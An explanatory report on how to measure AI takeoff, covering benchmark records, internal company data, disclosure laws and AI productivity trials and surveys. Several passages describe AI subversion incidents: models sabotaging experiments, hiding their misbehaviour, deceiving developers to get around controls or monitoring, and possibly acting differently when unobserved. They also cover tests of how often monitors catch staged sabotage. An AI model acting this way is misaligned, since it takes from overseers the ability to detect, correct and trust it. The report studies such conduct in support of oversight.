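# Direct data and benchmark records in the study of AI takeoff

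## AI takeoff and what one would have to measure

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or in which its effect on the world grows steeply. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good, who predicted in 1964 that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". The prospect is less remote now that AI companies use their own systems to write code and run experiments. A takeoff's length matters mainly because it determines how much time people have to notice it and respond.

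### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by duration. On his scale, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, regards this scale as common usage. The scale does not define when a takeoff starts or ends.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) proposed measuring takeoff from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy, weighted by economic value, to when it could readily do all of them. He gave even odds that this interval lasts under three years and a one-in-four chance that it lasts under one. Both figures assume that AI able to do all these tasks arrives by 2100, and he warned that they were not robust.

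This clock measures what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Davidson separates this capability takeoff from impact takeoff, the growth of AI's actual effects. He expected impact to lag because new technologies spread slowly, workers and firms resist replacement, and people hesitate to hand over important decisions. AI might take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to being able to do all of them, but about ten years to go from actually doing 20% to doing more than 95%. He made two exceptions. An AI system with goals its developers never intended might suddenly act against them, in which case impact takeoff would be faster than capability takeoff. He also expected the two takeoffs to run close together inside AI companies, where regulation is light and the incentive to use the best tools is strong. AI companies are therefore a good place to look for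 the earliest signs of takeoff.

### Jumps, accelerations and steep slopes

Arguments about AI takeoff often fail to distinguish between a jump, a lasting acceleration and high speed. Suppose the best AI system's score on a test rises by 5 points a year. If one new system gains 20 points at once and its successors go back to gaining 5 a year, the record contains a jump, or discontinuity, which is a single advance far above the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of past progress it equals, which is four here. If the yearly gain instead rises from 5 points to 10 and stays there, progress has accelerated without a jump. If the gain had been 30 points a year all along, there would be no jump or acceleration, but the best systems would still go from hopeless to nearly perfect in a little over three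 years.

Astral Codex Ten, a blog that explained Davidson's model to general readers in 2023, compared this smooth but rapid progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. Older writing calls a smooth takeoff "slow", which is misleading because if early AI tools already speed up research a little, the field is further along at every date than it would be if it had to wait for one great breakthrough.

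Davidson's estimates suggest that a smooth takeoff could be quick. He measures progress in effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. He expected effective compute to grow at least fivefold a year by then, and possibly a hundredfold. The gap would close in a little under six years at the lower rate and in two years at the higher rate.

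The gap might be much smaller. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger takes roughly ten times the compute to train. At the higher rate, a tenfold gap would close in about six months. Davidson also gave good reasons to expect a wide gap. AI may be far better at some tasks than at others, so that it automates the first 20% with methods that are of little help with the rest. Machines have arguably taken over more than 80% of the cognitive work that people did in 1700, most of it in farming, without coming close to general intelligence. Even assuming no discontinuity, he gave a probability of about 15% to a takeoff of under a year. A history of records without jumps is therefore no evidence that takeoff would be slow.

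### The research loop

AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, is a cycle in which researchers think of a possible improvement, write the code to test it, run an experiment and study the result. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sketches a typical month at a leading company, in which most of the computing power goes into one large training run. Several teams share the rest, and each runs about one small training experiment a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at a small scale get a larger test, and those that pass it go into the next big model.

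The main inputs to AI development are researchers' work, compute for experiments and compute for training, and the output is a more capable model. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out how the inputs combine and why measurements from different points of the process can differ widely. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the growth rates of the two factors add up. If each factor supplies half of the growth and only software speeds up, software must improve three times as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. If software supplies two thirds of the growth, it must improve 2.5 times as fast.

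Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, using a Cobb–Douglas model in which the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of experiment compute. If experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling the speed of discovery takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speedup, she arrives at a range of four to nine. Keeping up the new pace takes even more labour, perhaps ten times as much, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. If experiments matter more than labour, the necessary uplift is larger. Under a wide range of assumptions, though, a company whose researchers work twice as fast is nowhere near doubling its progress.

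AI takeoff is possible because a better model can write code or design experiments that help produce the next model sooner. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes this software loop from two slower ones, in which AI improves chip design and then chip manufacture. The software loop has the shortest lag because training a new model takes less time than building a factory, so AI will probably automate it first.

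Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on returns to research. If each doubling of total research effort more than doubles software efficiency, every round can support more AI researchers than the last and take less time. If efficiency less than doubles, progress slows unless other inputs grow. Past data on algorithms are consistent with either outcome, though 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says there is a good chance that returns are high enough for the loop to speed up.

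Bottlenecks could slow AI takeoff. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine AI that makes the coding part of research about 100 times faster, but they estimate that overall software progress would be only about five times faster because someone must still choose the experiments and wait for them to finish. Toner and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of researchers and policy experts, describe several possible outcomes, which would look much alike early on. The remaining human tasks might permanently limit the pace of progress, automation might take over those tasks one by one, or people might keep finding new work that AI cannot yet do. Progress might also level off even under heavy automation, because each improvement contributes too little to the next.

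Researchers studying takeoff would want observations from every part of the loop. The list below draws largely on indicators proposed by Toner and colleagues and by Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*.

| Part of the loop | What one would want to observe |
|---|---|
| Researchers' work | Number of staff; how they divide their time; the size of the tasks they hand to AI, and how often they must step in |
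| Compute for experiments | The amount and its growth; number of experiments; the share that AI systems designed |
| Compute for training | Size of the largest runs; the split between training, experiments and service to customers |
| Software progress | How much compute it takes, year by year, to reach the same result |
| More capable models | What the best internal model can do; when staff began to use it; how long before its release |
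| Feedback | How much slower research would go without AI |

The last row matters most for takeoff, but it can't be measured directly. Kokotajlo and Lifland define an AI R&D progress multiplier as the number of weeks a company would need, without recent AI tools, to match the software progress it makes in one week with them. Even an insider with every log file has to estimate this number, because no company does the same research twice, with and without AI.

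### Direct data, proxies and benchmarks

Measurements of the development process itself, such as those in the table, are direct data. Companies keep most of them private, partly for commercial reasons. Outsiders therefore use proxies, which are observable quantities that stand in for the ones they can't see. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) criticises extrapolating whatever is easiest to measure, and instead lists more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it.

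The most common proxy is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. METR, a research group in Berkeley, gives AI models software tasks and compares the results with the time a human programmer needs for the same work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The newsletter Understanding AI reports time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023); 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024); and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025).

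A dated sequence of best results like this is a record history. It tracks the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at each date, so a weaker model released in between would not appear in it. From GPT-4 to o1 the record doubled about every six months, and from o1 to GPT-5 about every four. This could be an acceleration, but with three dated points it could also be an accident of when companies chose to release their models.

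The example also shows how a proxy can differ from its target. These four results don't show how many people or experiments went into each model, or what stronger systems the companies already had. The tasks also cover only part of a researcher's job. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small language model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code and without a clear test of success.

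Direct data also need interpretation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) disclosed that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Few outsiders had seen a figure of this kind before. However, it measures effort, and OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such figures, because the tasks that resist automation become the new bottlenecks.

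### Why economic output is a poor substitute

Statistical agencies regularly publish figures on economic output, and if AI transforms the world, its effects should appear in those figures. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defined slow takeoff as world output doubling over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects that economic growth is a delayed effect of AI's abilities. He argues that the point that matters for safety is the point of no return, when people lose most of their power to reduce the danger. This would also result from AI's abilities, but perhaps from different ones and after a different delay, so there is little reason to expect it to coincide with the growth. One very expensive AI system advising a political faction could change who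 holds power long before AI was cheap enough to replace ordinary workers. He accepts that growth might instead come first.

As a historical parallel, Kokotajlo says that by 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, while world output had not yet departed from its old trend. A commenter on the essay disputes this with figures showing that Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. If so, growth in Europe had already picked up, and an observer of the right region could have seen it. This objection weakens the parallel more than the argument, which requires only that the two delays differ.

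Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) find in a preliminary draft, *Is Software Eating the World?*, that national accounts systematically mismeasure AI, partly because firms obtain it through cloud services, which blurs the line between buying a service and investing in an asset. Economic output is still a reasonable measure of impact takeoff once that takeoff is well under way, but it changes too late to be a useful measure of capability takeoff.

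That leaves benchmark records as the main public evidence, and there are signs that they can differ greatly from what happens inside the companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmark scores with the task lengths that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. Evidence can also stay hidden when an outside evaluator has access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study its research from within, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Toner and colleagues think AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin to act outside the company. People without access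 therefore need to know how much they can infer about a company's internal research from public records, and whether those records would reveal a change in time to matter.

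## Why data on AI development is hard to obtain

AI companies already hold much of the information that would show how far AI has taken over their research, including their compute spending, payroll and code. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that draw on such records and on new surveys and experiments. They rate how feasible each metric would be to collect and how sensitive it would be to share, and the two ratings often differ. Staff surveys are easy to run and reveal little to competitors. A breakdown of compute by purpose is also fairly easy to produce, but it is among the most sensitive figures a company has.

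### What the direct data would consist of

The capital share of R&D spending is the percentage of all R&D costs, including salaries, that goes to compute. A company that spends $6 billion on compute for R&D and $4 billion on other R&D costs has a capital share of 60%. The share should rise if AI systems take over work that staff used to do. Accountants could calculate it from existing records, but it is hard to interpret because a larger training run, a change in chip prices or waste could also raise it.

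A breakdown of compute by activity would remove some of this ambiguity. Companies divide their compute among training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and internal inference, which means running models for the company's own staff. If internal inference grows much faster than the compute used to serve customers, the cause is more likely to be automation than business growth. Companies already track their compute closely to control costs, but to produce this metric they would also have to sort every job into a category, and two companies might sort the same job differently.

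How researchers spend their time is a more direct measure of their work. Chan and colleagues suggest software that uses AI to classify what researchers are doing from their screens, such as writing code, designing an experiment or checking an AI system's output. If researchers spent less time doing the work and more time directing and checking AI, that would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss thinking done away from the screen, and it could not distinguish light work from intense concentration. It would also raise privacy concerns among staff.

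Automating AI research could lead a company to employ fewer researchers or more. It might cut its research staff if a few people with AI tools could do the work of many. But as long as AI cannot do everything, the people who do the rest become more valuable, and the company may hire more of them. Headcount could therefore keep rising until automation is nearly complete. Outsiders can estimate headcount from LinkedIn, but not how much performance varies among researchers. Chan and colleagues would infer that variation from confidential figures such as salaries and individual compute budgets. A widening gap in performance might mean that some researchers get far more out of AI tools than others.

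Other metrics concern control over the research. A subversion incident is an attempt by an AI system to undermine R&D work, such as by sabotaging an experiment or hiding its own misbehaviour. A rising number of incidents would mean the company needs more oversight. Deciding what counts is hard because a model that misunderstood its instructions can do the same damage as one that pursued its own goal. A company can also count only the incidents it detects. Chan and colleagues propose a separate test in which staff tell a model to attempt sabotage in a copy of the company's systems and record how often the monitors catch it. If the monitors caught half of these attempts, ten detected incidents in real work would suggest about twenty in all. This estimate is rough because a model might behave differently when nobody has told it to misbehave.

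Companies could also list which actions AI systems may take without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. The list might not match practice if managers grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. Researchers could fill out a short questionnaire about AI's part in each major decision, but they might understate it to protect their own reputations.

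Compute efficiency, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given score, measures a result of the work, while the other metrics describe how the work is done. Companies could estimate it roughly from existing data, but an accurate figure might require training models they have no other use for. Even an accurate figure would not show whether people or AI systems had found the improvements.

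A company that collected all fourteen metrics might still notice a takeoff late, because most of the metrics record automation that has already happened. If one last human task, such as setting research direction, limited the pace of progress, the metrics would show heavy automation without much acceleration. Automating that task could then speed up progress enormously while barely changing the capital share or researchers' use of time. Direct data would reduce uncertainty about AI takeoff but would not reliably predict when it starts.

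### What keeps the data out of reach

Much of the data is commercially sensitive. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pre-training, the first stage of training a model. Competitors can learn from these figures how large a company's resources are and how productively it uses them. The targets a company sets for its researchers could reveal its strategy, and a detailed list of the permissions it gives its AI systems could expose weak points in its security.

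The strongest models are often unreleased. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with unpublished information about how the companies used them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Someone with only public access could not have studied either. This is a serious gap for the study of takeoff, because a company's newest internal model is likely to be the one that speeds up its research most.

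Companies also keep different records, or none. To find out how often AI-written code has defects, a company must know which code AI wrote. Most work mixes human and AI contributions, and many companies would need new software to tell them apart. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has proposed a common standard for labelling AI-written code. Even with a shared standard, "human review" might mean a quick glance at one company and a detailed audit at another, so their defect rates would not be comparable.

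Research output has no natural unit. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Estimates of how much AI helps therefore depend heavily on whether they measure code or productivity. Discoveries are also hard to count, because the value of one can depend on the size of the experiment. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ computing operations and 26 times as efficient at 30 times as many, a roughly fourfold difference in its advantage.

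Those who hold the data have an interest in how outsiders interpret it. Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. In contrast, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods for the research organisation RAND, that much of the evidence on AI's role in AI research comes from researchers at leading companies, who have incentives to emphasise that role. Because these biases run in opposite directions, readers can't correct for them by adjusting every report the same way.

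The section on automated R&D in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on internal evaluations, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. Anthropic chose this evidence about its own risks. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it summarised the results without publishing the evidence, so most readers could not check it. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was weak evidence.

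Some past data cannot be recovered. One threshold in OpenAI's safety framework is AI that helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a highly capable mid-career engineer would, relative to how those researchers worked in 2024. Unless someone recorded in 2024 how long their tasks took, nobody can measure that baseline now. Having the same researchers work without AI tools for a week would not recreate it, because they have since acquired new habits and skills, and their jobs may have changed. A company could still reconstruct its past capital share from invoices and payrolls, and it can retest old models if it has kept them. The missing data matter most for detecting an acceleration, which requires a reliable measurement of the earlier pace.

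### What companies must disclose

The main disclosure rules for AI developers come from US states and the European Union. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). The table compares California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU Code of Practice. Most of its content comes from METR's guide for AI company staff (2026).

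| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Generally over 10²⁵ training operations |
| What the public sees | Safety framework; a report with each release | Same, with a more detailed framework | Summaries, where they are necessary to assess or reduce risk |
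| What the authorities receive | Summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | Same | Safety framework; a full report before a model enters the EU market |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Both state laws reserve their heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They focus on catastrophic risk, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The harm must come from a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Companies may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must generally explain the redactions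 and keep the full text for five years.

California's law requires a company to publish a report when it makes a model available to others, but not when only its own staff use the model. For internal use, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any catastrophic risk assessment it has made, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The office must keep these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators removed these assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements.

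Companies must report some incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. These resemble subversion incidents as Chan and colleagues define them. Companies must report the deception only if it occurs outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They would probably not have to report a model that falsified the results of a minor experiment. The reports are also exempt from California's public records law.

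New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) notes that the public will have no right to see the incident reports under the state's records law. A week after the portal opened, New York's attorney general announced a dedicated enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must also file a disclosure statement containing whatever information the responsible state office requires, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The office may therefore have some discretion to ask for more than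 the law lists.

The EU Code is a detailed guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, and the Act is binding whether or not a company signs the Code. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed it. Meta declined, so it must show its compliance another way. A signatory's report to the European AI Office describes the model's architecture and capabilities and explains why its risks are acceptable. The AI Act also requires some disclosure of training compute, but its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The models most relevant to AI takeoff may stay outside these rules until the company prepares to sell them.

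California, New York and the EU do not specifically require companies to report their capital share, how many researchers they have, how those researchers spend their time or how much compute goes to each activity. The same is true of the permissions given to AI systems, AI's part in major decisions and how much AI speeds up research. Risk assessments may include results of capability and misalignment tests, and companies must report the most dangerous subversion incidents. The rules leave out most of the data one would want for studying takeoff because legislators wrote them to prevent catastrophes and gave little attention to the pace of research.

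If a company's internal model doubled the speed of its research in March, and the company released a new model in October, SB 53 would not require it to publish any measurement of the speedup, either before the release or with it. The state might receive summaries of the risk from internal use, but the company would not have to include the speed of its research in them. SB 53 protects employees with responsibility for risk if they report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. An employee who knew only that research had doubled in speed would probably not be protected for reporting it.

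### Confidentiality and disclosure

The best argument for confidentiality is that disclosure could help rivals go faster. A detailed breakdown of compute would show competitors which methods a leading company had invested in. If they copied those methods, disclosure meant to help people monitor AI takeoff could speed it up. Publishing details of internal models can also help attackers. METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), calls for more openness about unreleased models but accepts that transparency sometimes reduces security. *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*, PulseAugur's summary of a METR proposal, adds that developers who must report the risks they discover have a reason to avoid discovering them.

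These arguments justify withholding details more than totals. A competitor who learns that a company's capital share is 80% still doesn't know which experiments the company runs. The total alone might show that heavy automation is effective, which could encourage competitors to imitate it. But OpenAI published its ratio of AI agents' work to human work, so companies don't treat every such number as secret.

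The case for disclosure is that research could accelerate inside a company well before the effects reach the public. Governments would then not know that anything had changed when deciding whether to require more human involvement or better security. California's legislators found that voluntary reporting by AI developers was not consistent enough to protect the public. In March 2025, METR advised the US government to measure how much leading developers have automated their R&D.

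Sarma and colleagues think that outsiders who inferred automation from indirect signals would estimate it far less accurately than people with the companies' own measurements. More automation does not guarantee faster progress, so disclosure would be much more useful if it covered results such as compute efficiency as well as how much work AI does.

Companies face a collective action problem. One that publishes its figures alone bears all the commercial and political disadvantages, while its rivals learn from the figures without disclosing their own. If every company reported the same figures at the same time, none would be singled out. Sarma and colleagues suggest voluntary industry commitments or information-sharing agreements that governments help to arrange.

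### Proposals for controlled access

Controlled access lets a few trusted people see data that the public does not. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting systems, and they name four promising metrics: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, subversion incidents, compute use by activity, and the capital share. Governments could then publish industry-wide totals or averages.

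Publishing only industry averages would protect companies, but it could hide the start of a takeoff. Suppose there are five companies of equal size, and one triples its research speed while the others stay the same. The average speed rises by only 40%, which looks like a modest improvement across the industry. With so few companies, each could also subtract its own figure to work out the average of the other four. Industry averages might be good enough for the public, but an agency that has to act on a takeoff would need each company's figures.

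Sarma and colleagues propose that companies share internal productivity metrics, logs of code changes and analyses of their research process with regulators or independent evaluators, potentially through a "trusted consortium". They do not specify who would run the consortium, whether companies could refuse to take part or what it could publish. They are more concrete about the stage before sharing, in which each company would start recording the number and length of experiments that AI agents run, the share of code the agents write, their error rates and the kinds of problems researchers give them. Companies could keep the data internal for now, but in a standard format that would make later sharing easier. These records would be worth keeping even if no consortium formed, because nobody could recreate the baseline afterwards.

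Voluntary access has given METR non-public evidence from AI companies, but the companies can limit what it publishes. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR gave each of the four companies a private report, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence would appear, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. Such control can leave readers without information, as when Anthropic redacted parts of METR's later assessment of Anthropic's research. METR also depends on the companies for access and for tokens, the units in which they charge for using their models.

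Illinois has made a form of controlled access compulsory. SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require independent safety audits of frontier AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. METR explains that from 2028 large developers must give an auditor all the material reasonably necessary for a yearly audit. They may require the auditor to work on their premises, limit copying and sign a confidentiality agreement. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the findings. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. As the law stands, auditors will check only whether companies have followed the required safety procedures. Legislators could use the same arrangement to verify measurements of R&D automation, which would address both commercial secrecy and the companies'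 stake in the results.

Authorities that receive confidential reports also need a safe way to share them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel between states. Any organisation that collects secrets from several AI companies becomes a target for attackers. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers stole a key for access to public models in 2026 and later that year probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. A consortium with research records from every leading developer would be a much more tempting target.

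## Surveys, code counts and productivity trials

Most of the public direct data concerns uplift, the factor by which AI tools speed up a person's or company's work. It comes from experiments with software developers, surveys of people who use AI in their jobs, and counts of the code that AI companies produce. The results range from a slowdown in early 2025 to an eightfold rise in code output a year later. They differ partly because the tools improved and partly because "uplift" has several meanings.

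### Three meanings of uplift

People who get AI tools change what they work on, so METR (2026) separates three measures of uplift. Uplift on old tasks compares the time people need, with and without AI, for the work they would do if they had no AI. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the work they choose once they have it. Uplift in value is the increase in the value of their total output.

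METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four code changes, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for a code change. The engineer still spends half the day on each activity, and so produces four documents and eight code changes. The original day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times code changes, it rises by a factor of 1.41.

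The three numbers diverge as AI gets better at some tasks than at others. If a code change used to take five hours and now takes one, they become 1.67, 3 and 2.24. Value is normally between the other two, but the order can reverse if people misjudge where AI helps them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a case in which the gap is probably wide. In April 2026 the company's model, Claude, made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But no one would have spent four years on the work, so the time saved is a poor measure of what the fixes were worth. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for an extreme case, work that people do only because AI has made it easy. The relevant measure for AI takeoff is value, meaning contribution to better AI systems, which is also the hardest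 of the three measures to observe.

### Trials with and without AI

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) used a randomised trial to measure AI's effect on developers' speed, rather than relying on their own impressions. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer.

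The slowdown was measured with the tools of February to June 2025, among people working on code they already knew well, so it doesn't show what AI does for programmers in late 2026. The gap of about 40 percentage points between the programmers' impressions and the measured effect is of more lasting interest, because every staff survey depends on the same kind of impression.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and collected more than 800 tasks. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less. Both intervals include zero effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

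METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because by then many developers disliked working without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

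A productivity trial can miss gains from AI if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer submits nine tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and holds back one that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without. The trial would show no speedup, yet over all ten tasks AI saves 16% of the time.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, against 6% overall. Developers could apparently tell to some extent where AI would help, which supports METR's explanation. But 12% is modest. The missing tasks would have to be very different from even the most promising ones in the data to bring the overall figure near a doubling of speed.

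The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had withheld tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. If others did the same, the 19% slowdown was too pessimistic even for the AI tools of the time.

Coding agents, which work on their own for long stretches, also made the trials harder to run. A developer who turns to a second task while an agent works on the first can't easily say how long the first one took. Some developers left some of the tasks they had to do without AI unfinished, and one finished none of them.

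Since few people will now work without AI, *we need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests comparing each generation of models with the next. METR piloted a version of this in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active work to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

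Because METR sets the task, participants cannot hold back the work that would gain most from AI. But the pilot covered a single task with a clear measure of success, which is the kind of work AI does best. It also measured the gain over an earlier model without measuring how much that model itself helped.

### What workers say about their own uplift

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers were multipliers between 1.4 and 2.

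Even the lower figures may be too high. Looking back, the median respondent put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3, but METR's first trial was recording a slowdown that spring. The two groups did different work, so the results don't directly contradict each other. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave lower answers than any other group. METR also examined seven respondents who had reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond.

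Logs of AI use depend less on memory, but they are also biased. METR (2026) used January 2026 transcripts from seven of its technical staff to estimate that a coding agent cut the time for the tasks they gave it by factors of 1.5 to 13. This range measures uplift on new tasks and omits work for which the staff used no agent. METR treats it as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, describes a survey of 16 technical staff about Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling). Anthropic gave more weight to whether staff believed that the model, with better tooling, would probably be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the report, none of the 16 did.

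METR reviewed this evidence in March and April, with access to the questions. The lowest answer that staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. The survey therefore didn't distinguish a 1% chance from a 45% chance, a difference that matters a great deal for a severe risk. Staff read in the title and opening lines that Anthropic would use their answers to decide whether the model had crossed a safety threshold. In the key table, they answered questions about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do, and recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances under 1%.

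Five of the 16 had first given a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five to clarify what they meant, and four then said the chance was below half. The fifth never answered the question directly, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing reply as a no. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. Even so, checking only the alarming answers biases a survey, because misunderstandings that produced low answers stay uncorrected.

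METR still agreed that the risk from this model was very low, but mainly because of outside evidence, such as months of public use without credible reports that it had automated a field of science. METR also warned that even better questions about replacing a researcher could miss much faster progress. If AI did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only set the direction, progress might be far faster without any researcher being replaced.

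A month after the report, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about a newer model, Mythos Preview. The median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much as without AI. The question covered only projects that people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude most Cadillac tasks, but Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. The rise in the median from two to four doesn't show that uplift doubled in a month, because both the sample and the model changed. METR had newer staff polls, from October, for its later assessment of the company.

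### Eight times as much code

Code counts don't depend on anyone's judgement of their own productivity. Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code merged into its shared codebase per engineer per day held steady from 2021 to 2024 and had reached eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. The company says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

It also says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. Such shares depend heavily on which code one counts. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated the share at an earlier date as around half of merged lines, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including single-use scripts.

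Kwa tries to work out from the eightfold rise how much faster researchers have become at their whole job. He uses a production function, a formula that converts amounts of different inputs into an amount of output. The simplest is the Cobb–Douglas rule:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at one half. He also assumes that AI gives no help with other work, so the second factor stays the same. Eight times as much code then multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.83.

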